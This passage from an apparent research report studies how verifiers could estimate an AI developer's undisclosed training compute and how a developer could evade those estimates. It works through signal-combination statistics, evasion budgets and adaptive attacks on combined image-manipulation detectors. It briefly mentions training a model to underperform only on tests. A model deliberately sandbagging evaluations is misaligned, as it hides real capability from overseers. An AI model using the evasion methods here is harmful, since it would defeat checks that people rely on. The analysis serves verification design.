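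The constants are also too uncertain to give a reliable estimate of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, twice the difference that the verifier is looking for. Errors in the five constants partly offset one another within the range of the fitted runs, but they may not at 48 trillion tokens, which is almost a hundred times beyond that range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested such extrapolation on four published sets of training runs. They fitted the law in the standard way, searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Depending on the set, the equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. This compute is what the verifier wants to estimate. Another popular method, which fits parabolas to groups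 of runs with equal compute, would not solve the problem. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that it is biased even on noise-free data, and that fitting the full law largely avoids the bias.

### The choice of text

E depends on the test text as well as on the limits of models. Legal boilerplate is more predictable than poetry, so each test text needs its own constants. A model whose tokenizer splits text into longer tokens also has a higher loss per token. The verifier can correct for this by converting the loss to bits per byte, dividing it by ln 2 times the average number of bytes per token.

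Correcting for the developer's training data is harder. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted losses on one text against losses on another for more than 6,000 checkpoints. Models trained on the same data lay close to a single curve, almost regardless of their size, optimiser or architecture. Changing the training data moved them to a different curve. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that datasets also differ substantially in how quickly loss falls with scale, so β changes too.

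Further training moves a model along the curve its losses follow, while different data puts it on another curve. Losses on several texts could therefore show that a model's data was unusual before anyone accuses its developer of extra training. The verifier still needs reference models trained on similar data to estimate how far along the curve the model has moved.

### What a profile over tokens adds

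The average loss does not show which tokens a model has learned. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a given token typically stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. They modelled each drop with an S-shaped curve and called its midpoint the token's learning time. Many tokens have early learning times and progressively fewer have late ones, which produces the smooth scaling law for the average loss. The same token dropped at nearly the same point in runs with different random seeds. The pattern also held across 50 complete runs of a smaller model, with budgets of 1 to 35 billion tokens. These runs are closer to a verifier's problem, because a verifier also examines a finished model.

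A loss profile could therefore work as a set of markers. If learning a token lowers its loss by 2 nats, the 0.014-nat drop in average loss between 12 and 48 trillion training tokens would come from about 7,000 tokens in every million. A verifier who knew which ones could test the model on those alone, and a small shift in the average from some other cause would matter much less. However, the verifier would have to train reference models that far to find the tokens learned late, and Wang and colleagues' longest run is 160 times shorter than the violator's.

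Learning times also depend on the developer's choices. Models tend to learn rare tokens late, so a data mixture rich in chemistry papers would teach the model chemical names earlier and make the run look longer. Wang and colleagues made the loss fall 11% faster by giving more weight to text that the model was ready to learn. The tokenizer also matters here, although it barely changed the whole-text curves above. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that a larger vocabulary lowers the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raises it on the 20,000 rarest. A verifier could mistake this pattern for a short run.

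If a model recalls a passage poorly, its training corpus may have been large. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each, then trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models memorised a text less well in the larger corpus. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also reports that, among public models, OLMo 3 memorises a smaller share of its data than OLMo 2 at equal model size, and attributes the difference to OLMo 3's larger corpus.

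To estimate compute from how well a model remembers a passage, the verifier would have to know how often the passage appeared in the training data. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 64 exposures for substantial word-for-word recall, and one with 8 billion needs about 16. Repeated data makes recall ambiguous even when the total number of training tokens, D, is fixed. Ten passes over 1 trillion tokens and one pass over 10 trillion both give D = 10 trillion, but the first model sees each document ten times and will remember far more of it. Memorisation can also distort the rare-token part of a loss profile, because the documents with the rarest words are typically memorised most, as *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found in a small model.

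### Traces of training order

Models remember recent training data better than older data, and *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations encode how recently it trained on something. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues used this recency effect to build a test meant to let a developer prove that someone else's model derives from its own.

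The test takes a random sample of the developer's training examples and the step at which each one appeared. For each example, it subtracts the log probability under an unrelated reference model from the log probability under the suspect model, because some text is easier to predict. It then computes the rank correlation between these differences and training order. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's, only chance can produce a correlation, so the test gives an exact false positive rate.

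The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can distinguish them from chance. With a million examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a true correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰). A later version still showed it after another 2.3 trillion (p < 10⁻⁴), though that test needed 256 million tokens of queries. One Pythia model was apparently mislabelled as trained on deduplicated data, because it showed the order of the ordinary dataset with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

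This test would be a strong check on a developer's claims about which data it used, but a weak check on how much. If the developer discloses the order in which the model trained on 12 trillion tokens, the test can confirm that the model saw those tokens, but not that it saw nothing else. Extra training after the declared data should weaken the trace, and a verifier with suitable reference models might notice. Extra training before the declared data may not weaken the trace, so a violator could declare only the last quarter of the run.

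The test also needs the ordered training data, or at least an ordered sample of it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using a sample such as the Wikipedia articles when developers are unwilling to disclose everything. A dishonest developer could invent the order after training by sorting examples according to the probabilities that the finished model gives them, and the result would look like a strong trace. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the order before training, for instance by giving the verifier a cryptographic hash of it.

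### From benchmark scores to compute

Benchmarks don't require any of the developer's training data. The method that Epoch AI uses to infer undisclosed compute from them has five steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve s = 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − c))), where s is the score and x is the base-10 logarithm of compute.
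3. Invert the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score: x = c + (1/a) · ln(s/(1 − s)).
4. Hold out some of the scores, fit again and check that the estimates remain reasonable.
5. Combine the result with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

On an invented benchmark with a = 2 and c = 24.5, a score of 73% gives x = 25.0, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Going from 50% to 52%, in the middle of the curve, raises the estimate by 10%, while going from 95% to 97%, near the top, raises it by 84%. A benchmark that most models have nearly mastered is therefore almost useless for estimating compute.

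Epoch AI also recommends fitting to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only reference models that turned compute into performance at least about as well as Meta's Llama 3 family. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) shows why efficiency matters. In benchmark results for 77 models in 21 families, one general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, this factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9, but each family had its own line. The best reference models for a suspect are therefore others in its family, whose compute figures come from the same developer. If that developer understates every figure by a factor of four, including the suspect's, the family's line shifts by the same factor and the false declaration fits as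 well as a true one would have.

Epoch AI applied the procedure to 11 models with undisclosed compute, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when comparing Chinese and other developers using data from January 2025. It called these estimates more speculative than most in its database and reported that adding them barely changed the overall trends. That is reassuring about the trends, but only the companies can check the 11 estimates.

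Epoch AI grades its compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with margins of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 respectively. A "likely" estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Epoch AI assigns the grades by judging which inputs are uncertain, not from measured errors. If the errors in log compute follow a normal distribution, the violator's fourfold understatement is 2.1 standard deviations at the "confident" grade, 1.0 at "likely" and 0.7 at "speculative", so only a "confident" estimate would give a verifier much reason for suspicion.

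### What separates capability from compute

Capability level, a single score built from many benchmarks, makes the errors easier to compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it for 179 models from 38 benchmarks, treating each score as a function of the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. They related capability to training compute F by

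capability = k · ln F + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k is 0.168, so a fourfold increase in compute is worth 0.23 units. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations they used to measure it, and with those values the same 0.23 units would imply 7 times or 3.2 times the compute.

**Algorithmic progress** raises b. Newer models need less compute for the same capability, so a verifier who calibrates on older ones will overestimate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by about a factor of 6 per year, with a range from 1 to 50 depending on the Llama family used. Their estimate from the most efficient models of each period is about 9. Earlier work led by Ho, on pre-training from 2012 to 2023, gave about 3. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which also counts the benefits of distillation and reasoning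 training, gave 16 to 60. These rates measure somewhat different things, but a verifier has to choose one. If the reference models are a year old, an honest developer's model will seem to have used between 3 and 60 times its real compute, and that range is too wide to settle a dispute over a factor of four. If a developer wastes compute on poor data or a bad recipe, the verifier will underestimate instead.

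Distillation also leads to overestimates, so Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their calculation. Accounting for distillation compute is also inconsistent. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the compute the stronger model, or teacher, uses to score the training text, at 2 FLOP per teacher parameter per token, but leaves out the teacher's own training. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, scoring the text takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student.

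Reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores far more than the same compute would in pre-training, so it usually pushes the estimate up. Ho and colleagues give OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a capability of 2.28 and GPT-4o 1.77, a gap that their formula converts to 21 times the compute. Much of that gap probably comes from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning when answering, which isn't training compute. If a developer uses a lot of compute on reinforcement learning for little gain, the estimate can fall below the true total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N operations for each token the model writes during reinforcement learning, which is the usual 8N plus 2N for a pass through a reference model.

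Reference figures for compute often omit reinforcement learning. Prignano and colleagues exclude it from their own model's compute, and for a competing model, MiniCPM5 2B, they count only a middle stage of 1 trillion tokens. Curves fitted to such undercounts give estimates that are too low.

**Benchmark contamination** means that test questions were in the training data, often by accident. It biases the compute estimate upwards. On the invented benchmark above, memorised answers that lift a score from 85% to 90% raise the estimate by 70%. **Deliberate underperformance** on tests biases the estimate downwards.

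Most errors that arise without deception therefore make honest developers look like violators. A verifier could reduce this risk by asking whether the declared compute would have been enough to reach the model's capability with the most efficient known recipe. Capability would then be evidence only of the minimum compute used, so many violators who trained inefficiently would pass.

### The price of a lower score

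An evader can change the shape of a weight spectrum and lower quantization loss without changing the model's outputs. Capability is closer to a conserved feature, because an evader cannot change it without losing what the evasion was meant to protect. To make the model's actual capability match the declaration, the violator would have to give up the 0.23 units gained from the extra compute. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so this loss would put the model about five months further behind its competitors.

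A developer can manipulate a model's loss more easily than its capability. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a numerical score. If the developer multiplies all these scores by 1.2, their ranking stays the same, but a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident and its loss rises. Customers can recover the original probabilities exactly by setting the sampling temperature, which divides the scores, to 1.2. The verifier can correct for the change just as easily by finding the temperature that gives the lowest loss and recording that loss.

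Fine-tuning is harder to undo. Three of the Pythia versions on which the training-order test did worst had losses of 4.5 to 5.6 on pre-training text, compared with about 3 for the original models. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these developers would escape detection only by badly degrading the model. That is reasonable for a model meant to continue web pages, but a chat assistant might get worse at that task and still be useful to its customers. The increase in loss is also more than a hundred times the 0.014 nats that separate the declared run from the true one, so a much smaller increase would be enough to hide the violation.

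The easiest way to evade a capability test may be to leave the model unchanged and attribute its performance to better training methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an honest developer whose methods are nine months newer than those of the reference models would also appear to have used about four times the compute it declared.

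## A worked estimator that combines four signals

Quantization loss, the weight spectrum, the loss profile and capability level can each give an estimate of the number of training tokens, D. There appear to be no published figures for how the errors in these estimates correlate or how hard each signal is to change, so the estimator below uses invented values for these and for the standard errors. It is a toy meant to show how accuracy, correlation and evasion interact.

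Suppose that each signal estimates log₁₀ D with a normally distributed error and a standard error of 0.5, or about a factor of three in D. For the developer who declared 12 trillion tokens and used 48 trillion, the true value of log₁₀ D is 13.68 and the declared value is 13.08, so the verifier is trying to detect a difference of 0.60.

### Averaging the four estimates

Let σ be the standard error of each estimate and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of an average of n estimates is

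σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the standard error of the average of the four signals is 0.25, half that of a single signal (σ). If every pair of errors correlates at 0.5, it is about 0.40. Adding more signals of the same kind would barely reduce it further, because the standard error never falls below σ√ρ, which is 0.35 at that correlation.

If the verifier raises an alarm when the average exceeds the declared value by 1.645 standard errors, it will wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers. It will catch the fourfold violator 33% of the time with a single signal, 45% with four signals that have a correlation of 0.5, and 78% with four independent signals.

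A plain average is the best linear choice only when the signals are equally accurate and equally correlated. In general the verifier wants the weights w that minimise the variance wᵀSw, where S is the covariance matrix of the errors, subject to the weights adding up to 1. The solution is

w = S⁻¹1 / (1ᵀS⁻¹1),

where 1 is a vector of ones. Physicists use this rule, the best linear unbiased estimate, to combine measurements of one quantity, and *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) sets out the derivation.

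The rule can give a signal a negative weight. *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) shows that, with two estimates, the less accurate one gets a negative weight when their correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger. With standard errors of 0.3 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.7, the weights are 1.18 and −0.18. The second signal mostly repeats the first signal's error, magnified, so subtracting a fraction of the second signal cancels part of that error.

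With this negative weight, raising the second signal by 1 lowers the estimate by 0.18, which an evader could exploit. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that with negative weights the correlation must be accurate, or the stated uncertainty may be too small. A verifier could rule out negative weights. In this example that means dropping the second signal, which raises the standard error only from 0.29 to 0.30.

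### An evader who changes one signal

If four signals are equally accurate and an evader lowers one of them by 1, a factor of ten in D, the mean falls by 0.25. The median is the average of the middle two signals, so how far it falls depends on where the altered signal started. On average it falls by about 0.18 if the errors are independent and about 0.14 if their correlation is 0.5. If the evader lowers all four signals by 1, the mean and the median both fall by 1.

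The difference between the mean and the median grows with the size of the change. Lowering one signal by 2.41 lowers the mean by 0.60, which hides the whole violation. The median falls by at most 0.21 on average with independent errors, or 0.15 with correlated ones, however far the evader pushes a single signal. The median is also nearly as accurate as the mean. Its standard error is 0.27 with independent errors, compared with 0.25 for the mean, and both are about 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5.

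### Checking whether the signals agree

Four estimates of one unknown leave three spare comparisons, and the verifier can use them to check whether the signals agree. For equally accurate, equally correlated signals, the test statistic is

T = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / [σ²(1 − ρ)],

where the xᵢ are the four estimates and x̄ is their mean. For an honest model, T follows a χ² distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Its average is 3, and it exceeds 7.8 in 5% of cases. With a general covariance matrix, the verifier computes (x − μ̂1)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ̂1), where μ̂ is the best linear estimate. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) points out that minimising this quantity over μ̂ gives the same answer as inverse-covariance weighting, so the estimate and the test come out of one calculation.

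Suppose the evader lowers one signal by 1. The mean falls by 0.25, which leaves the altered signal 0.75 below it and the other three 0.25 above it. The squared deviations add up to 0.75. If the errors are independent, we divide by σ² = 0.25, and T rises by an expected 3. If their correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 0.125 and the expected rise is 6. A shift of 2 quadruples these rises to 12 and 24. With independent errors, the chance of an alarm is 27% for the smaller shift and 84% for the larger. With correlated errors, it is 52% and 99%.

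Correlation therefore makes the estimate worse and the consistency test better. Each signal's error has a part that all four signals share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging can't remove the shared part, so the mean becomes less accurate. But the shared part cancels when the verifier subtracts one signal from another, so the differences between correlated signals are normally small and an altered signal stands out more.

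The effect reverses if the errors tend to offset each other, as those of quantization loss and the weight spectrum might when learning rates vary. With a correlation of −0.2 between every pair of errors, the standard error of the mean would be 0.16, but a shift of 1 in one signal would raise T by only 2.5.

An evader who knows about the test will spread its changes across the signals. Each row of the following table shows one way to lower the mean by 0.60, so that the estimate of the violator's compute equals, on average, the amount it declared.

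| Signals altered | Fall in each | Chance of an alarm, independent errors | Chance of an alarm, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.41 | 95% | over 99% |
| Two | 1.20 | 50% | 83% |
| Three | 0.80 | 19% | 35% |
| Four | 0.60 | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the test raises an alarm no more often than it does for honest models.

### The shift that no consistency test detects

Any set of changes to the four signals can be split into a shift shared by all four and a remainder that averages zero. For example, lowering one signal by 1 is the same as lowering all four by 0.25, then lowering that signal by a further 0.75 and raising the other three by 0.25. The shared shift changes only the mean, and the remainder changes only T. An honest run with 44% fewer tokens would also lower all four signals by 0.25, on average, so no statistic computed from the four estimates can distinguish the shared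 shift from a smaller run.

Economists face a more general version of this problem. They often have more equations than unknowns and use the extra ones to test whether their model is right. Sueishi (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity*, studied small departures from a model in large samples. The departures that standard tests can detect are orthogonal to those that bias the most efficient estimator, so the size of the test statistic does not indicate the size of the bias. A researcher who is reassured by a pass is assuming that harmful departures usually come with detectable ones, which the data cannot confirm. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, had already argued that such tests give little information about whether the underlying equations are valid.

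For compute verification, the assumption is reasonable against a static evader, who would probably disturb the four signals unevenly, but an adaptive evader can try to shift them evenly.

The same limitation can hurt honest developers. If a nuisance variable such as unusually good data raises all four signals equally, the model still passes the consistency test 95% of the time, and the verifier then trusts an estimate that is too high. Extending a result by Guggenberger and Kumar, Sueishi shows that when the first test in this two-stage procedure has a 5% false alarm rate, the second can wrongly reject a true claim in 95% of cases or more, whatever its nominal error rate.

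A failed test is also hard to interpret, because it shows that the signals disagree but not which of them are wrong. Dropping the outlier can make the estimate worse. In the third row of the table, the evader lowers three signals by 0.80 each, so they average 12.88 while the untouched one stays at 13.68. A verifier who drops the outlier is left with only the three altered signals, which give an estimate of about 7.6 trillion tokens, less than the developer declared.

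### Putting a price on each change

Signals differ in how much it costs to change them, and a verifier can use that in choosing the weights. Let cᵢ be the cost of lowering signal i by 1 and B the most the evader will spend, which should be close to the value of the violation. If the evader lowers signal i by sᵢ, the weighted sum falls by

Σwᵢsᵢ = Σ(wᵢ/cᵢ)(cᵢsᵢ) ≤ max(wᵢ/cᵢ) · Σcᵢsᵢ ≤ B · max(wᵢ/cᵢ).

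The evader reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on the signal with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The verifier can lower the limit by moving weight from that signal to the others until all the ratios are equal. Each weight is then proportional to its signal's cost, and the worst-case bias is at its minimum, B/Σcᵢ.

But the signals that are hard to change may be inaccurate, so the verifier must trade bias against random error. The next table shows this tradeoff for four signals with independent errors and an evader with a budget of 2. In its invented figures, quantization loss is the most accurate signal and one of the two easiest to change. Capability is the least accurate and the hardest to change, because the evader has to give up real performance. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the standard error and the worst-case bias.

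| Weights | Quantization loss (error 0.3, cost 1) | Spectrum (error 0.5, cost 1) | Loss profile (error 0.5, cost 3) | Capability (error 0.6, cost 10) | Standard error | Worst-case bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse covariance | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Proportional to cost | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
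| Smallest combined error | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The weights that work best on honest models work worst against this evader, who can hide the fourfold violation by using 1.2 units of its budget to change quantization loss alone. The weights in the last row raise the amount needed to 5.2 units, more than twice the budget. They do this by reducing the most accurate signal's weight from 0.51 to 0.12 and more than tripling the least accurate signal's weight.

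*Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2018) develops the general theory for economic models whose equations hold only approximately. The analyst first sets limits on how wrong each equation may be, then chooses weights that balance variance against the worst bias within those limits. In a model of demand for cars, the new weights shrank the confidence interval by a factor of three or more in some cases.

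They also show that one can't determine from the data how large the limits should be, so they recommend reporting how large an error would overturn a finding. A verifier could do the same with the evader's budget. Suppose the weights in the last row give an estimate equal to the declaration. Allowing for both ordinary error and evasion, the verifier can rule out a fourfold excess with 95% confidence only if the evader's budget is below about 0.7. If the budget is 2, the verifier can rule out only an excess of 5.6 times or more.

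Costs also matter when the evader tries to pass the consistency test. We can apply the same costs of 1, 1, 3 and 10 to the earlier example, which takes the plain mean of four equally accurate signals. Lowering quantization loss alone by 2.41 costs 2.4 units and triggers an alarm 95% of the time, if errors are independent. Splitting the change between quantization loss and the spectrum costs the same and cuts the risk to 50%. Adding the loss profile raises the cost to 4.0 units and cuts the risk to 19%. To match an honest smaller run, the evader must also lower capability, which brings the total cost to 9.0 units.

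No weighted sum can raise the evasion cost above those 9.0 units, since the evader can always lower every signal by 0.60. Most of the 9.0 units come from lost capability. If the evader can lower measured capability without losing much real capability, for instance by training the model to underperform only on tests, the cap falls for every choice of weights.

### What economists found about manipulable scores

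Lenders, schools and search engines also score people and firms who know roughly how the score works. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker who wants to estimate a hidden quality from one observable measure. Each agent inflates the measure in proportion to the weight the decision-maker puts on it and to the agent's own skill at gaming, which the decision-maker can't see.

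In the paper's main example, a decision-maker who ignores gaming gives the measure a weight of 1, because that fits the data collected beforehand. Agents then inflate the measure so unevenly that the mean squared error is 1.00, no better than ignoring it. Repeatedly refitting the rule to new data eventually leads to a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit but improves accuracy overall, because agents game less and the measure becomes more informative.

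Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult because the data appear to justify 0.74 once agents game less. A verifier would be similarly tempted to raise a low weight. If quantization loss has a low weight, few evaders will bother to alter it, and it will look like a reliable signal that deserves more weight. Giving it more weight would restore the incentive to alter it.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several measures. The best score gives some of them less weight than the data would justify and others more, so that it stays correct on average. A measure gets less weight if it is noisy or if people differ widely in their ability to distort it. Ball considers an intermediary who publishes only the combined score, so that the decision-maker can't undo the weighting. For compute, a technical body could publish the joint estimate without its four components. Ball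 finds that estimates are even more accurate if the decision-maker can commit to a rule directly, as a treaty might require.

In both models, the harm comes from people inflating a measure by different amounts. If everyone inflated it by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract that amount and lose nothing. This correction is a poor fit for compute verification because honest developers don't evade at all. A verifier who assumed that every developer had lowered quantization loss by 0.5, and added 0.5 back, would overestimate every honest developer's compute.

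*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in which a smartphone app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. In some weeks the researchers paid participants to change one habit, such as the number of calls they made, and used the responses to estimate how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple measures such as average call length were easier to change than complex ones such as its variability. The researchers then offered rewards to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the rule worked, the performance of standard methods fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a rule that accounted for how hard each habit was to change.

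These results support moving weight towards signals that are hard to distort, but people changing their phone habits for small rewards are weaker adversaries than an AI developer facing a fine of 3% of turnover, and Ball proves that accuracy falls as the stakes rise. Keeping the rule secret may not help, because developers who guess differently about it would distort their signals in different ways, and that variation is what reduces accuracy.

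### Where real models would break the assumptions

**Linearity** fails in two places. The toy example assumes that each further unit of change adds the same amount to an evader's cost, but some changes add almost nothing at any size. Once an evader has written the code to rescale a model's channels, a large rescaling takes no more effort than a small one. If the verifier can't undo such a change, the signal's cost is effectively zero, and cost-proportional weighting gives the signal no weight.

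The toy calculation also assigns a separate level of effort to altering each signal, but one alteration, such as rescaling channels, can move several. A more realistic calculation would list the possible alterations, record how far each one moves every signal, and find the one that lowers the estimate most per unit of effort. The most dangerous would be an easy alteration that moves all four signals together, because it would defeat both the estimate and the consistency test. Verifiers could also consider nonlinear rules such as the median. Ball constructs nonlinear rules that beat the best linear one for some populations, but considers those particular rules unrealistic.

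**Known costs** are a strong assumption, since the verifier knows only the cheapest method of evasion that someone has found so far. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake, their robust rule's average squared error rose from 1.9 with the true costs to 10.8 when it assumed costs twice as high and ignored the links between behaviours. Ordinary regression had an error of 3,961, though they designed the simulation to show how badly regression can fail. Refitting the regression after each round of gaming took more than a thousand rounds to approach the robust rule's accuracy, which is too many for a verifier who sees a few large models a year.

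Both tests in the toy example depend on knowing the covariance of the errors. If the verifier assumes independent errors when the true correlation is 0.5, the test on the mean wrongly flags 15% of honest developers instead of 5%, and the consistency test's chance of detecting a shift of 1 in a single signal drops from 52% to 12%. If the verifier instead assumes a correlation of 0.5 when the errors are independent, the consistency test wrongly flags 27% of honest developers' models.

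Combining four signals requires estimating four variances and six correlations. Even if all of the roughly 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP had published their compute, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. Smaller models would provide more data, but the signals' errors may correlate differently in those models, and an evader's model may not follow the pattern found in honest developers' models at all.

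## Combined detectors of manipulated images

A joint estimator is most vulnerable to a single change that moves all its signals together. Nobody appears to have looked for such a change in a language model, but researchers who study image classifiers have looked for the equivalent for about ten years. Their experiments show when combining weak tests helps.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. People still see a cat, but the classifier labels it a dog. Training a classifier involves computing how each weight should change to reduce the error. Attackers usually hold the weights fixed and use the same calculus to compute how each pixel should change to increase the error, then take a small step and repeat. The total change, or distortion, is often measured as √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one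 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white gives a distortion of 1, and turning four gives 2. A good defence forces attackers to make larger changes, so distortion corresponds to the evasion cost.

### Three combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one, and believed they were the first to study the question systematically. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and its defences. They drew 100 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and attacked the ones that the classifier got right.

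**Feature squeezing** compares the classifier's answers on the original image and two simplified copies. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The two simplifications were chosen so that each would catch changes the other misses. If the classifier's probabilities differ too much between any two versions, the system flags the image. This seemed to work against static attackers, who ignore the defence. The detector was right 99.74% of the time on a test set that was half honest and half manipulated. A simpler version that used only smoothing scored 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against stronger static attacks.

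**Specialists+1** uses 21 classifiers for ten classes. One is a generalist trained on all ten. Each class also has two specialists, one trained on the classes it is most often confused with under attack and one trained on the rest. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a class agree on that class, the system accepts the answer with full confidence. The designers assumed that an attacker could not fool all of them at once.

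For the last combination, He and colleagues used three unrelated detectors built by separate teams, and raised an alarm if any of the three did. The first is a network that learns to recognise manipulated images from their pixels. The second learns to recognise them from the classifier's inner layers. The third measures how unusual an image looks in the classifier's final hidden layer.

The table gives the average distortion that an adaptive attacker needed.

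| Defence | Images | No defence | Components alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | colour 3.86, smoothing 1.57 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | colour 0.945, smoothing 0.205 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three unrelated detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On MNIST, where each digit has 784 pixels, feature squeezing raised the distortion an attacker needed from the equivalent of turning two black pixels white to the equivalent of turning 23. Colour reduction alone accounts for most of this increase, and adding smoothing raised the distortion by only another 23%. Smoothing on its own barely helped, and with a larger filter it made the attack easier, cutting the required distortion to 0.61.

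On CIFAR-10 the combination is not really weaker than colour reduction alone, although the figures make it look that way. An image that passes the combined test gets nearly the same probabilities in all three versions, so it almost always evades colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction alone most likely missed some better attacks. Each figure in the table is only the smallest change that someone has found, and the same limit applies to any estimate of how hard a test is to evade.

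The specialists raised the distortion needed to fool them by 81%, but this figure may overstate their benefit because the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer, chosen at random, while the baseline of 1.38 seems to come from attacks that could produce any wrong answer. The three unrelated detectors raised the required distortion by about 60%. He and colleagues describe the resulting distortion as still imperceptible and barely more than the strongest single detector requires.

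### One search against every detector

The attacker doesn't have to beat the detectors one after another. It can combine them into a single quantity and let an optimiser reduce that. The basic attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′),

where the first term is the squared distortion, J is a penalty that stays high until the classifier gives a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between them. Against the specialists, He and colleagues replaced J with the sum of the penalties for every classifier that knows the target class. Against the three detectors, they took the highest detection score and turned it into an eleventh class, "manipulated", which wins whenever any detector would raise an alarm. An ordinary attack on this enlarged classifier, aimed at any wrong class except the eleventh, fools the classifier and all three detectors at once.

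Colour reduction was harder to include because it rounds pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so gradients don't show the attacker how to change the image. He et al. left the colour-reduced copy out of the gradient calculation and checked during the search whether that copy also fooled the classifier. This worked on every image when they used several random starting points. Quantization loss also depends on rounding, and an evader could handle it the same way.

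He and colleagues suspected that transfer made the search easier. An attack transfers if an image made to fool one detector also fools another that the attacker ignored. They measured how often this happened with the three unrelated detectors:

| Image made to fool | Passes pixel detector | Passes inner-layer detector | Passes final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
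| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The final-layer detector added almost nothing, because it missed more than 90% of the images made to fool the other two. The pixel and inner-layer detectors each caught about half of the images made to fool the other. Yet an attacker who optimised against all three still needed little extra distortion, because the attacker needs only one nearby image that passes every test. So even if changes that lower one compute signature often leave another untouched, this is weak evidence that a developer can't lower both.

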